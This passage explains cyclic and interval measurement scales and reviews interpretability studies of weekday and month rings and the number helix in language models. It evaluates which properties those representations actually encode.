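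A three-place order fixes the second failure. Going forward from 0°, one reaches 50° before 70°. Adding 300° to all three angles leaves their cyclic order unchanged, since going forward from 300°, one reaches 350° before 10°. Mathematicians call a structure with this property a cyclically ordered group. It has a cyclic order, which is preserved when the same element is added to any three elements, and its addition has an identity element, which leaves everything unchanged, and an inverse for each element.

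Measurement theorists call measurement based on concatenation "extensive." *Periodic extensive measurement* (Luce, 1971) covers quantities that repeat. It cites Hölder's axioms, Ladislav Rieger's 1940s papers on cyclically ordered groups, and two papers on the nature and measurement of angles.

The n elements of a finite cycle can be numbered from 0 to n − 1 in exactly one way that preserves both their order and their sums. Let e be the identity, u the next element after it, and ⊕ addition round the cycle. Adding any x keeps the cyclic order, so x ⊕ u must be the next element after x. Adding u repeatedly therefore visits every element in turn. If we assign 0 to e, 1 to u, 2 to u ⊕ u, and so on, ⊕ corresponds to addition modulo n, which means adding the numbers and subtracting n whenever the result reaches n. No other numbering works, because e has to be 0 and u has to be 1. There is therefore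 no choice of unit, as there is when measuring the lengths of rods.

The fixed identity rules out rotations. Shifting every number by the same amount would break the sums, unless the shift is a whole number of full turns. Concatenation fixes the zero of a ratio scale for the same reason.

No month is a natural zero, so the sum of two months depends on how the months are numbered. January plus February is March if January is numbered 1, but February if January is numbered 0. Steps such as "three months later" do have a natural zero, "no months later", and their sums don't depend on how the months are numbered. For example, seven months plus eight months is a full year plus three months. The question "what is two months after November?" adds a step to a month, and its answer is a month. A network could answer it by rotating a ring of months, which requires equal steps on the ring but no zero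 month.

### Sums without neighbours

An encoding can preserve every sum modulo 12 and still put neighbouring months far apart. If January to November are numbered 1 to 11 and December is 0, placing month x at position 5x modulo 12 on an evenly spaced ring puts neighbouring months five positions apart.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
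| Month | Dec | May | Oct | Mar | Aug | Jan | Jun | Nov | Apr | Sep | Feb | Jul |

February and March are months 2 and 3, and their sum, 5, is May. Month a is at position 5a modulo 12 on the ring, so February and March are at positions 10 and 3. These add up to 13, which is 1 modulo 12, the position of May. Addition works this way for every pair of months because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). But January and February are five steps apart on the ring, and January's neighbours are August and June.

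The circle of fifths in music is a similar rearrangement. It orders the twelve notes of the chromatic scale in steps of seven semitones, so notes next to each other on a piano are far apart on the circle.

The only multipliers that keep all twelve months distinct are 1, 5, 7 and 11. Any map that preserves sums is a multiplication, because month k is the sum of k copies of month 1 and must therefore map to k times the position of month 1. If the multiplier m shares a factor greater than 1 with 12, some months collide. Multiplying by 4, for example, sends both January and April to position 4. If m shares no such factor, ma and mb coincide only when a − b is a multiple of 12, so each month gets a different position.

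Of the multipliers 1, 5, 7 and 11, only 1 and 11 keep neighbours together, since multiplying by 11 modulo 12 is the same as multiplying by −1, which reverses the ring. Combining these four multipliers with the twelve rotations gives the 48 rearrangements that keep equal steps equal. For weekdays, all six multipliers from 1 to 6 give such rearrangements because 7 is prime, but only 1 and 6 keep neighbours together.

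Conversely, the uneven ring with steps of 20° and 40° keeps every month next to its neighbours, but rotating by a fixed angle no longer corresponds to adding a fixed number of months. Cyclic order and addition are therefore independent, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

| What the positions preserve | Admissible transformations | Number for twelve evenly spaced positions |
|---|---|---|
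| Cyclic order only | any stretching that keeps the direction round | unlimited, since spacing is free |
| Cyclic order and equal steps | rotations | 12, or 24 with reflections |
| Sums only | multiplication by 1, 5, 7 or 11 | 4 |
| Cyclic order and sums | none | 1, which changes nothing |

### Networks that add round a cycle

Small networks trained on modular addition are a real example of sums without neighbours. The network receives two numbers below some n and has to output their sum modulo n. Researchers became interested in this task partly because of grokking, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes as a sudden change during training. After a long period in which the network seems only to memorise its examples, it starts to solve new ones, and its internal structure usually becomes simpler.

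*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The transformer placed the numbers on circles with a few different frequencies. On a circle of frequency k, the number a lies at the angle ka × 360°/113. This is the multiplication from the month example, with k in place of 5. Since 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 preserves all sums.

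The network could add angles because of the identity

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb,

together with the matching one for the sine. It then gave each possible answer c a score proportional to cos ω(a + b − c), which is greatest when c is the correct sum.

One circle of frequency 1 would separate the answers poorly, because the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. On a circle of frequency 40, that neighbour is about 127° away and scores −0.61. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer and about 0.39 for its neighbour, so combining a few frequencies separates the correct answer more clearly. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing individual frequencies, and found that removing one the network used made its predictions worse.

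Other networks add on circles in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found small networks that in effect average the two points. With a at (cos ωa, sin ωa) and b at (cos ωb, sin ωb), the midpoint is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

The second factor depends only on the sum, so pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The first factor depends on the difference and shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, where the midpoint is close to the centre and the sum is hard to recover from it. Using several frequencies helps here too, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

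By the four conditions for encoding, these networks are good examples of encoding addition round a cycle, because the sum corresponds to an operation on the vectors and the network uses that operation to produce its answers. They are poor examples of encoding cyclic order, because the addition table stays correct when every number in it is multiplied by the same k, so the task does not favour a circle on which 5 lies next to 6. Even if such a network used frequency 1, and so arranged the numbers in order round a ring, this would not show that it relies on which numbers are neighbours.

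Language models learn month names from text, which might favour calendar order for reasons unrelated to addition. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the circles of months in the models' activations support addition.

### The odds of a correct ring

A researcher who finds the months in calendar order around a ring can judge how surprising this is by counting the possible orders. Twelve points can be listed in 12! sequences, but this counts each cyclic order 24 times, because the list can start at any of the 12 points and run in either direction. The months therefore have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 distinct cyclic orders, while the seven weekdays have 6!/2 = 360.

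If every order were equally likely, a correct ring of months would occur by chance about once in 20 million tries, and a correct ring of weekdays once in 360. Accepting weekday rings with one pair of neighbouring days swapped raises the chance to 8 in 360, or one in 45, because there are seven such swaps.

These odds apply only to random arrangements. A slightly bent line also passes the test. If the months lie in order along a shallow arc, with January at one end and December at the other, they appear in cyclic order around any point between the arc and the straight line joining its ends, even though December and January are farther apart than any other pair. A network that encoded the months as an ordinary sequence from 1 to 12 could produce this arrangement. To support a cycle, the researcher also has to check that the step from December to January resembles the other steps, and preferably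 that the network can cross it in the same way as the others.

The odds also apply only if the researcher looked at one plane, chosen in advance. Ten principal components give 45 pairs to plot, or 900 plots across 20 layers. If these were independent random arrangements, the chance of at least one correct weekday ring would be about 92%. Real plots from neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but "one in 360" would still greatly understate the probability of finding a ring by chance. A correct ring of months would remain unlikely, with odds of about one in 22,000 after 900 plots.

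If the twelve centroids are affinely independent, some linear projection puts them in any chosen order. A search that uses the labels can therefore always find a perfect ring, so a ring found this way is not evidence that the activations encode a cyclic scale.

Holding out values restores some of the evidence. A researcher could choose the plane using eight months and then check where the other four land. The first can fall into any of eight gaps, the second into nine, the third into ten and the fourth into eleven. If all gaps are equally likely, the chance of a correct ring is one in 7,920. If the researcher chooses the plane using five weekdays and holds out two, the chance rises to one in 30.

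## The weekday and month circles

A ring of weekdays or months in a network's activations can support five claims. The weakest is that the activations distinguish the days or months. They may also preserve the cyclic order, and perhaps equal steps between neighbours. Positions between neighbouring days might have a meaning, such as a time of day. Finally, the network might do calendar arithmetic by moving round the ring. The evidence for these claims differs between weekdays and months, and some of it comes from a single model.

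### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles with a method that used no information about which words were weekdays or months. They used sparse autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 and for three layers of Mistral 7B. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many dictionary directions at once, so it tends to represent a circle with many similar directions, each covering one part. They therefore grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the results. They found circles of weekdays and months in both models, and a circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2.

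Calling the shape a circle simplifies it slightly. The first component of each group mostly reflects how strongly the group responds, and stronger responses give a larger ring, so the whole shape is more like a cone.

A flat cloud of points might also be two unrelated one-dimensional features plotted against each other. To exclude this, Engels and colleagues tested whether features were reducible in either of two ways. A feature is separable if some rotation makes its coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is a mixture if it combines features that are never active together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. To test for separability, they computed the mutual information between the two coordinates at 1,000 rotation angles and kept the lowest value. To test for a mixture, they searched for the narrow band that contained the most points.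 When they combined the two tests into one score, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2. When they combined the tests another way, months fell to 105th.

Neither test uses the day or month labels, so passing them is not evidence of calendar order. Seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon would get the same score whatever order the days were in. The evidence of order comes from colouring the points by day or month and looking at the plot. A ring in the correct order is much stronger evidence for months than for weekdays, by the odds given earlier.

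### Which day or month

To find out whether language models use the rings, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and similar prompts for months. They combined every weekday with steps of one to seven days, and every month with steps of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
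|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 correct answers for weekdays and 12 for months, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has clear rings. A ring therefore doesn't imply that a model can do calendar arithmetic.

In the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activations at the token that names the day or month. They took the first five principal components of these activations and trained a linear probe to map each day to its place on an evenly spaced circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the probe's two coordinates to Thursday's point and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. Those two coordinates were then the model's only information about which day the question named.

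The measure of success was the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a negative value means that the new answer scored higher. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In early layers, setting the two coordinates worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token.

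The weekday probe has five weights for each coordinate and only seven days to fit, so it could closely match many arrangements of the week, including wrong ones. Engels and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the weekday experiment in Mistral 7B with the sparse autoencoder's plane, which they had found without fitting labels. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the probe. The plane worked better at layer 6, where the difference was −2.32, compared with 0.029 for the layer-8 probe.

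These results are good evidence that later layers read the identity of the day or month from the plane. They don't show that the layers use the order of the days or months, because a lookup table would respond in the same way.

Another experiment moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral 7B to points in the plane at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. A table that divides the plane into seven sectors would also produce this result.

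*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, adds evidence from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear method to find one eight-dimensional part of the final token's activation that holds the starting month, and another that holds the starting day. When they swapped the month part between two prompts, the answer changed to match the new starting month in 93% of test cases. Swapping the day part changed the answer to match the new starting day in 99%. These results confirm that the model uses the identity of the day or month, but they don't depend on the days or months being arranged in a ring either.

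### Order round the cycle

The best evidence for the order of weekdays comes from *Spokes, not a Ring*, by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, although they mainly argue against a continuous ring. For each ring they fitted in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, they calculated the shortest closed route through the seven weekday centroids, using straight-line distances in the full activation space. The route always followed calendar order. Because this check involves no choice of plane and no fitting to labels, the one-in-360 odds of a chance match apply to each ring, but the results from neighbouring layers are not independent.

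Engels and colleagues found that the months of the year form circles in the first two principal components at many layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The first two components are a natural choice and require no labels, so chance is an implausible explanation for these circles too.

Patterns in ordinary text may explain the order. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), two papers show that training text reflects the similarity of nearby days and that this shapes the activations: *Symmetries in Language Statistics Shape the Geometry of Model Representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026).

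A small calculation shows why a circle should result. Suppose the similarity of two months depends only on how many months apart they are round the year. Let s(k) be the dot product of the vectors for two months k steps apart, and put these numbers in a 12 × 12 table. For any whole number m, the list of values cos(30°·mj), for months j = 1 to 12, is an eigenvector of the table. This means that multiplying the table by the list only rescales it. The scaling factor is

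λₘ = s(0) + s(1)·cos(30°·m) + … + s(11)·cos(330°·m).

The same holds for the list of sines. Subtracting the average vector removes the case m = 0, and principal component analysis then picks the lists with the largest factors. If s is 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, then λₘ = 1 + cos(30°·m). The largest remaining factor is 1.87, at m = 1. The first two components therefore place month j at an angle of 30°·j, so the months are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. In this example the circle accounts for only 37% of the variance, and the rest lies in faster cycles.

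A network that only tracks which words occur in similar contexts would have a ring of months in the right order, evenly spaced if the text is regular enough. The ring could exist without any later layer using the order, which may be the case in GPT-2.

Some evidence suggests that the order of days and months affects the model's outputs. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what day is four days after Monday, the model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours. The output probabilities therefore also form a ring, as they do for months. But a model that used ordinary addition and was sometimes off by one would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would combine a question about order, such as whether April comes before July going forward from February, with an intervention that moves one month past another on the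 ring.

### Equal steps

If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced round a circle, neighbouring days would be 51.43° apart. In the weekday plane of Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44.33° to 59.81° between neighbouring centroids. The largest angle is about a third larger than the smallest, so the days are only roughly evenly spaced.

That range alone doesn't rule out an encoding with equal steps, because a later layer might rescale the plane before using it. If seven points are evenly spaced on a ring, with two neighbours placed symmetrically about one axis, stretching the ring by 20% at right angles to that axis changes the steps to 60.0°, 49.2°, 44.4°, 56.4°, 56.4°, 44.4° and 49.2°. These steps range from 44.4° to 60.0°, almost exactly the range that Gupta and colleagues found. A layer that reversed the stretch would recover equal steps. Checking this explanation would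 require all seven angles in order.

If the steps are equal, one operation should take each day to the next. Finding such an operation in the full activation space proves nothing, for the same reason that a perfect linear fit to a few centroids proves nothing. In the plane of the ring, a linear map with an added constant has only six adjustable numbers but must meet fourteen conditions, two for each of the seven steps. A good fit there would be informative, especially if the researchers fitted the map on five of the steps and tested it on the other two.

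The evidence is weaker for the months. Engels et al. and Feucht et al. both trained probes with evenly spaced points as targets, which assumes equal steps instead of testing them. Distances from Wurgaft et al. suggest that, near the end of the network, the ring of answers may not be flat and evenly spaced. They averaged activations from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B over all questions with the same answer, then compared straight-line distances between these averages with distances along the ring of output probabilities. If both rings were flat and evenly spaced, the correlation would be about 0.99 for weekdays and 0.97 for months, but the measured correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. The low correlation for months could come from uneven steps, a ring that bends into other dimensions, or unevenness in the outputs.

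### Between neighbouring days

A cyclic scale for seven weekdays doesn't require anything between them, so the seven centroids could preserve the cyclic order even if the points halfway between Monday and Tuesday were meaningless. The claim that intermediate points have a meaning is stronger, because it treats the weekdays as samples from a continuous quantity such as the time of the week.

Engels and colleagues saw nothing between neighbouring days or months in the rings from the sparse autoencoders. They then tried phrases such as "very early on Monday", which moved Mistral 7B's layer 30 activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday", which moved it towards Tuesday. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They took this as evidence that the ring represents time continuously.

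Steering seemed to support that view. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, in calendar order, at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, and did the same for the twelve months. They moved the activation along the curve in 50 steps, for example from Tuesday to Friday, and the output probability shifted steadily from each day to the next. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

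They also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. Steering along the activation curve gave an average score of 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, where lower is closer. Straight-line steering gave 0.93 and 1.09. When they searched for activations that would produce the normal sequence of outputs, the resulting paths also followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did.

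Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because both curves pass through the days or months in calendar order by construction. The distance between two points therefore largely reflects the number of steps between them, and even two curves with somewhat uneven steps would show a high correlation. The order of the outputs is weak evidence of cyclic order for the same reason, since a curve through the centroids in alphabetical order would pass through the days in alphabetical order.

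The smooth changes in output are also expected near the end of a network. Suppose the logits for Thursday and Friday change linearly between the two centroids, from Thursday being 4 ahead to Friday being 4 ahead. Considering only these two days, the probability of Friday is then about 2% at the start, 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway and 88% at three quarters. The output changes smoothly even if the network never produces an activation between the two centroids on its own.

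Gupta and colleagues tested this by steering at an earlier layer. They fitted the same kind of curve to the weekdays at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, moved the activation around the curve at a constant speed, and observed the effect at layer 28 and on the output. The effect came in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Whether the change is smooth depends on where one steers. With the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering the weekday token at layer 2 again gave steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 gave smooth changes.

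Gupta and colleagues also measured how sensitive the layer-28 activation is to tiny changes in the layer-2 activation. Earlier work had found that the activations a network normally produces tend to lie where this sensitivity is low. On a map of the weekday plane, they found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each weekday. These regions extend inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel, which gives the paper its title. The table compares the sensitivity at points between the weekdays with the sensitivity at the weekdays themselves.

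| Model | Ratio for pushes along the ring | Ratio for pushes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In the two larger models, the pattern is strong along the ring but modest when all directions are weighted equally. In GPT-2 XL, it is weak along the ring and practically absent under equal weighting.

If the positions between weekdays had a meaning, some inputs should produce activations there, most obviously sentences that give a time of day. Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and found the same kind of shift as Engels and colleagues, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. The largest shift for a clock time was 6.30°. If the ring represented time evenly and each centroid stood for noon, midnight would be about 26° away, roughly four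 times as far. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

Almost all the variation due to clock time lay outside the weekday plane, in a direction at 88° to it. Gupta and colleagues tested which of the two the model uses with sentences that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring, halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the ring represented time evenly, the change would have been 12 hours. Moving the activation the same distance off the ring, along the direction that separates early from late, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents time of day in a form that affects its answers, but not as a position between weekdays.

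Another possibility is that a point between Monday and Tuesday means "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that expressed different degrees of confidence in two days, from "always" one and "never" the other to "sometimes" both. As the sentence became less certain, the activation at the final full stop moved inwards along one day's spoke. With evenly balanced wording, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain, but no further from the nearest spoke. For days that are two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, the activations also didn't pass through the day between them. The pattern held for five other kinds of wording, including stated odds and percentages.

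This experiment doesn't settle the question for neighbouring days, because their spokes were too close together for the two groups of activations to separate cleanly. It also used a different position from the steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, which studied the point just before the model names a day. If the model's answer is still uncertain at that point, its activations might still fall between two days.

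Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 times the ring's radius from their centre, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart, so some activations might have represented values between two days. To check, the researchers replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The earlier words had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them towards their neighbours. A position in the plane therefore reliably identifies a day only when compared with the positions of the other days in the same context.

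Together, these results are good evidence that the weekday ring of Llama-3.1-8B does not represent a continuous time of the week. Gupta and colleagues state several limits. Low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations a network normally produces. Weekday names among the possible outputs account for a substantial part of the sensitivity pattern, though not all of it. The curve between the centroids also depends on the fitting method, so another curve might pass through regions of lower sensitivity.

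They tested only weekdays, which are discrete, so an absence of intermediate values is less surprising than it would be for a continuous variable such as colour. Month names are also discrete, but dates provide values between them, since 30 April is closer to May than 1 April is. Modell and colleagues found evidence in text embeddings that dates may form a continuous ring, but they did not test this with an intervention. A test like the one for hours would steer the activation for "April" part of the way towards "May" and check whether the model predicts a later day of the month.

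### Addition round the ring

Feucht and colleagues investigated whether Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by rotating a ring. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with steps up to twice the cycle's length, and similar questions about weekdays and hours.

The model combines the month with the step at the final token in layer 18. Patching there provides evidence that the model adds ordinary numbers (6 + 8 = 14 for "six months after August") and then converts the sum to a month.

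Feucht and colleagues first ran the model on a month question, then patched the part of the activation that holds the result into a plain sum such as "3+5=". They expected the model to output 14 if the patch came from "six months after August". Over 60% of patches from months gave the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. The patch never made the model answer with a month.

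The patch could give either 3 or 15 for March, depending on the original question. The numbers 3 and 15 have the same position on a ring of twelve months, so the patched activation must contain more than that position. Even for month questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch gave the right sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly and failed only in converting the sum to a month.

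Patching in the other direction also worked. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of 6+8 into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". On patched month questions, it gave the expected answer about as often as it answered unaltered ones correctly. Across weekdays, months and hours, the lowest success rate was about 40%.

They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in the layer's main computing block, that contribute to addition in all the tasks. Turning them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain sums, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays, for steps within one cycle. These neurons use features that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers better than a cycle of 7 or 12.

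Weekdays fit this account less well. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday results into plain sums, the answers were consistently too large by 4, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In another experiment, the results were best when they numbered Saturday as 0, which would make Monday day 2. They can't explain either numbering and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days, but they are confident that it uses the addition neurons for weekdays, because turning those neurons off impairs its answers.

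The circle is also missing where the addition happens. Feucht and colleagues could recover a circle at the token that names the day or month in every layer they examined. At the final token, they could not reliably recover one until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to appear there by layer 18.

The model's mistakes give weaker evidence. With months numbered from January, Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the starting month's number plus the number of months added was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger. For weekdays, numbered from Monday, accuracy fell from 95% to 65%. On a ring, four months after November is the same turn as four months after January, so crossing the new year should make no difference. In measurement theory, changing the starting month is an admissible transformation of a cyclic scale with equal steps, but the model's accuracy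 depends on the starting month.

However, the size of this drop in accuracy depends on the model or the prompt, and the drop is not a general feature of how language models handle months. When Engels and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B a set of 144 month questions, 78 of which cross the new year, it got only one of the 144 wrong. This doesn't show that the model rotates a ring, since it could also add ordinary numbers and then convert the sum to a month without error.

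### Reconciling the interventions

Base-10 addition seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues' view that the models use the circles to compute, but the two groups intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the day or month name in early layers, before the model copied that information to the final token. Feucht and colleagues studied the final token at layer 18, where the model calculates the answer.

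Both results are possible if later layers read the month August from the ring and convert it to 8, and the model then adds 6. In that case, changing the position on the ring would change the answer, as Engels and colleagues found, even though no rotation takes place. Their interventions are therefore evidence that the models read the starting day or month from the ring, but not that the models add by rotating around it. The patching results in Llama-3.1-8B are direct evidence against addition on the ring.

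Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so it is less clear what Mistral 7B does. They also tested only questions that count forwards. The model might use the ring differently for a question such as "How many months are there from July to September?" They didn't analyse how the model converts 14 to February. The ring reappears at the final token after the addition, so it might contribute to that conversion, or it might only reflect the result.

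The table gives a verdict on each claim for the models in these studies. "Untested" means that no experiment described above tests the claim directly.

| Claim | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Supported, including use by the network | Supported, including use by the network |
| Cyclic order | Supported for the arrangement of the centroids; use of the order untested | Supported for the arrangement of the centroids; use of the order untested |
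| Equal steps | Roughly supported for the arrangement, with steps of 44° to 60°; use untested | Untested |
| Meaningful in-between values | Contradicted for time of day in Llama-3.1-8B; evidence against uncertainty, but unclear for neighbouring days | Untested |
| Addition round the cycle | Contradicted in Llama-3.1-8B for counting forwards, though its numbering of the days is unexplained; untested in Mistral 7B | Contradicted in Llama-3.1-8B for counting forwards; untested in Mistral 7B |

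## The number helix

Llama-3.1-8B answers month questions by adding ordinary numbers, so its calendar arithmetic depends on how it encodes numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied that encoding in Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that all three models place the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalized helix. A generalized helix advances along a line like a coiled spring, but it goes round several circles at once instead of one, each at its own speed.

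The helix has no single scale type because its line resembles an interval scale and its circles resemble cyclic scales. What it preserves therefore depends on which parts the network uses and how large they are.

### The formula

GPT-J has a single token for each whole number up to 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark took its activations for 0 to 360 after the first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also found that the first principal component of the activations for 0 to 99 rises in nearly a straight line. Their formula combines the two patterns:

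h(a) = C·B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

B(a) is a list of nine numbers calculated from a, and C is a matrix with one column for each of them. Linear regression finds the C that best reproduces the activations. The column for a gives the direction of the line, and each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature with its own circle. For whole numbers, sin(2πa/2) is always zero, so the circle with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

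The periods are partly the researchers' choice. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 because the wave with that period was large and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, though later experiments also supported keeping it.

The formula also has a limited range. Over the numbers 0 to 360, the first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of the space. The tokenizer doesn't explain the jump, since 99 and 100 are both single tokens. On an interval scale of magnitude, the step from 99 to 100 would equal the step from 98 to 99, so the case for such a scale extends only to 99.

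### Replacing a number with its fitted value

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers then ran a model on one sum, replaced the activation at the sum's first number with the helix's value for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose.

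They compared the helix with four alternatives: the full activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a. The table gives the average rise at the best layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
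| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the full activation, and the circles alone have 82%. The polynomial, which does much worse, can follow any gentle curve from small numbers to large ones but can't alternate between odd and even, so addition evidently needs the faster waves.

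The helix performs worse than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the activations may contain structure that the helix formula misses. On division by 5, the polynomial performs as well as the helix, which suggests that the task depends heavily on a smooth code for size.

Two controls make the addition result stronger evidence than patching alone. In the first, the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its values for the other 20%. The helix still outperformed the principal components, whereas a list that merely paired numbers with vectors would have had no values for the numbers left out. In the second, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, and the helix had no useful effect. A formula flexible enough to fit any arrangement would have worked despite the shuffling. The model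 can therefore use the vectors that the formula predicts for numbers left out of the fit, which is evidence that its activations encode more than each number's identity.

### Distances along the helix

Suppose that the columns of C are all at right angles. Let c be the length of the linear column and rᵢ the radius of the circle with period Tᵢ. The line contributes c²(a − b)² to the squared distance between the vectors for a and b. On a circle, the two numbers lie at angles α = 2πa/Tᵢ and β = 2πb/Tᵢ, so the circle contributes

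rᵢ²[(cos α − cos β)² + (sin α − sin β)²] = rᵢ²[2 − 2cos(α − β)] = 4rᵢ² sin²((α − β)/2).

Adding all the parts by Pythagoras's theorem gives

d² = c²(a − b)² + Σ 4rᵢ² sin²(π(a − b)/Tᵢ).

The distance between the points for a and b depends only on the difference a − b. Adding 7 to every number slides the helix along its line and rotates each circle by a fixed angle, which changes no distances. Such shifts are among the symmetries of an interval scale. But an interval scale must also rank differences by size, and on the helix a larger difference does not always give a larger distance.

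Suppose every circle has radius 1. Two numbers that are 10 apart coincide on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 and are 36° apart on the circle with period 100, so d² = 100c² + 0.38. Two numbers that are 5 apart coincide on the circle with period 5 but are on opposite sides of the circles with periods 2 and 10, each of which adds 4 to d². The circle with period 100 adds 0.10, so d² = 25c² + 8.10. Numbers that are 10 apart are therefore closer together than numbers that are 5 apart unless 75c² is greater than 7.72, which means c is greater than about 0.32.

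| Difference | Distance if c = 0.1 | Distance if c = 0.5 | Distance if c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 3.22 | 3.54 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 2.89 | 3.79 | 5.32 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 5.04 | 9.02 |

Even when c is 0.5, numbers 4 apart are closer than numbers 3 apart. The distance rises at every step only when c is above about 0.86.

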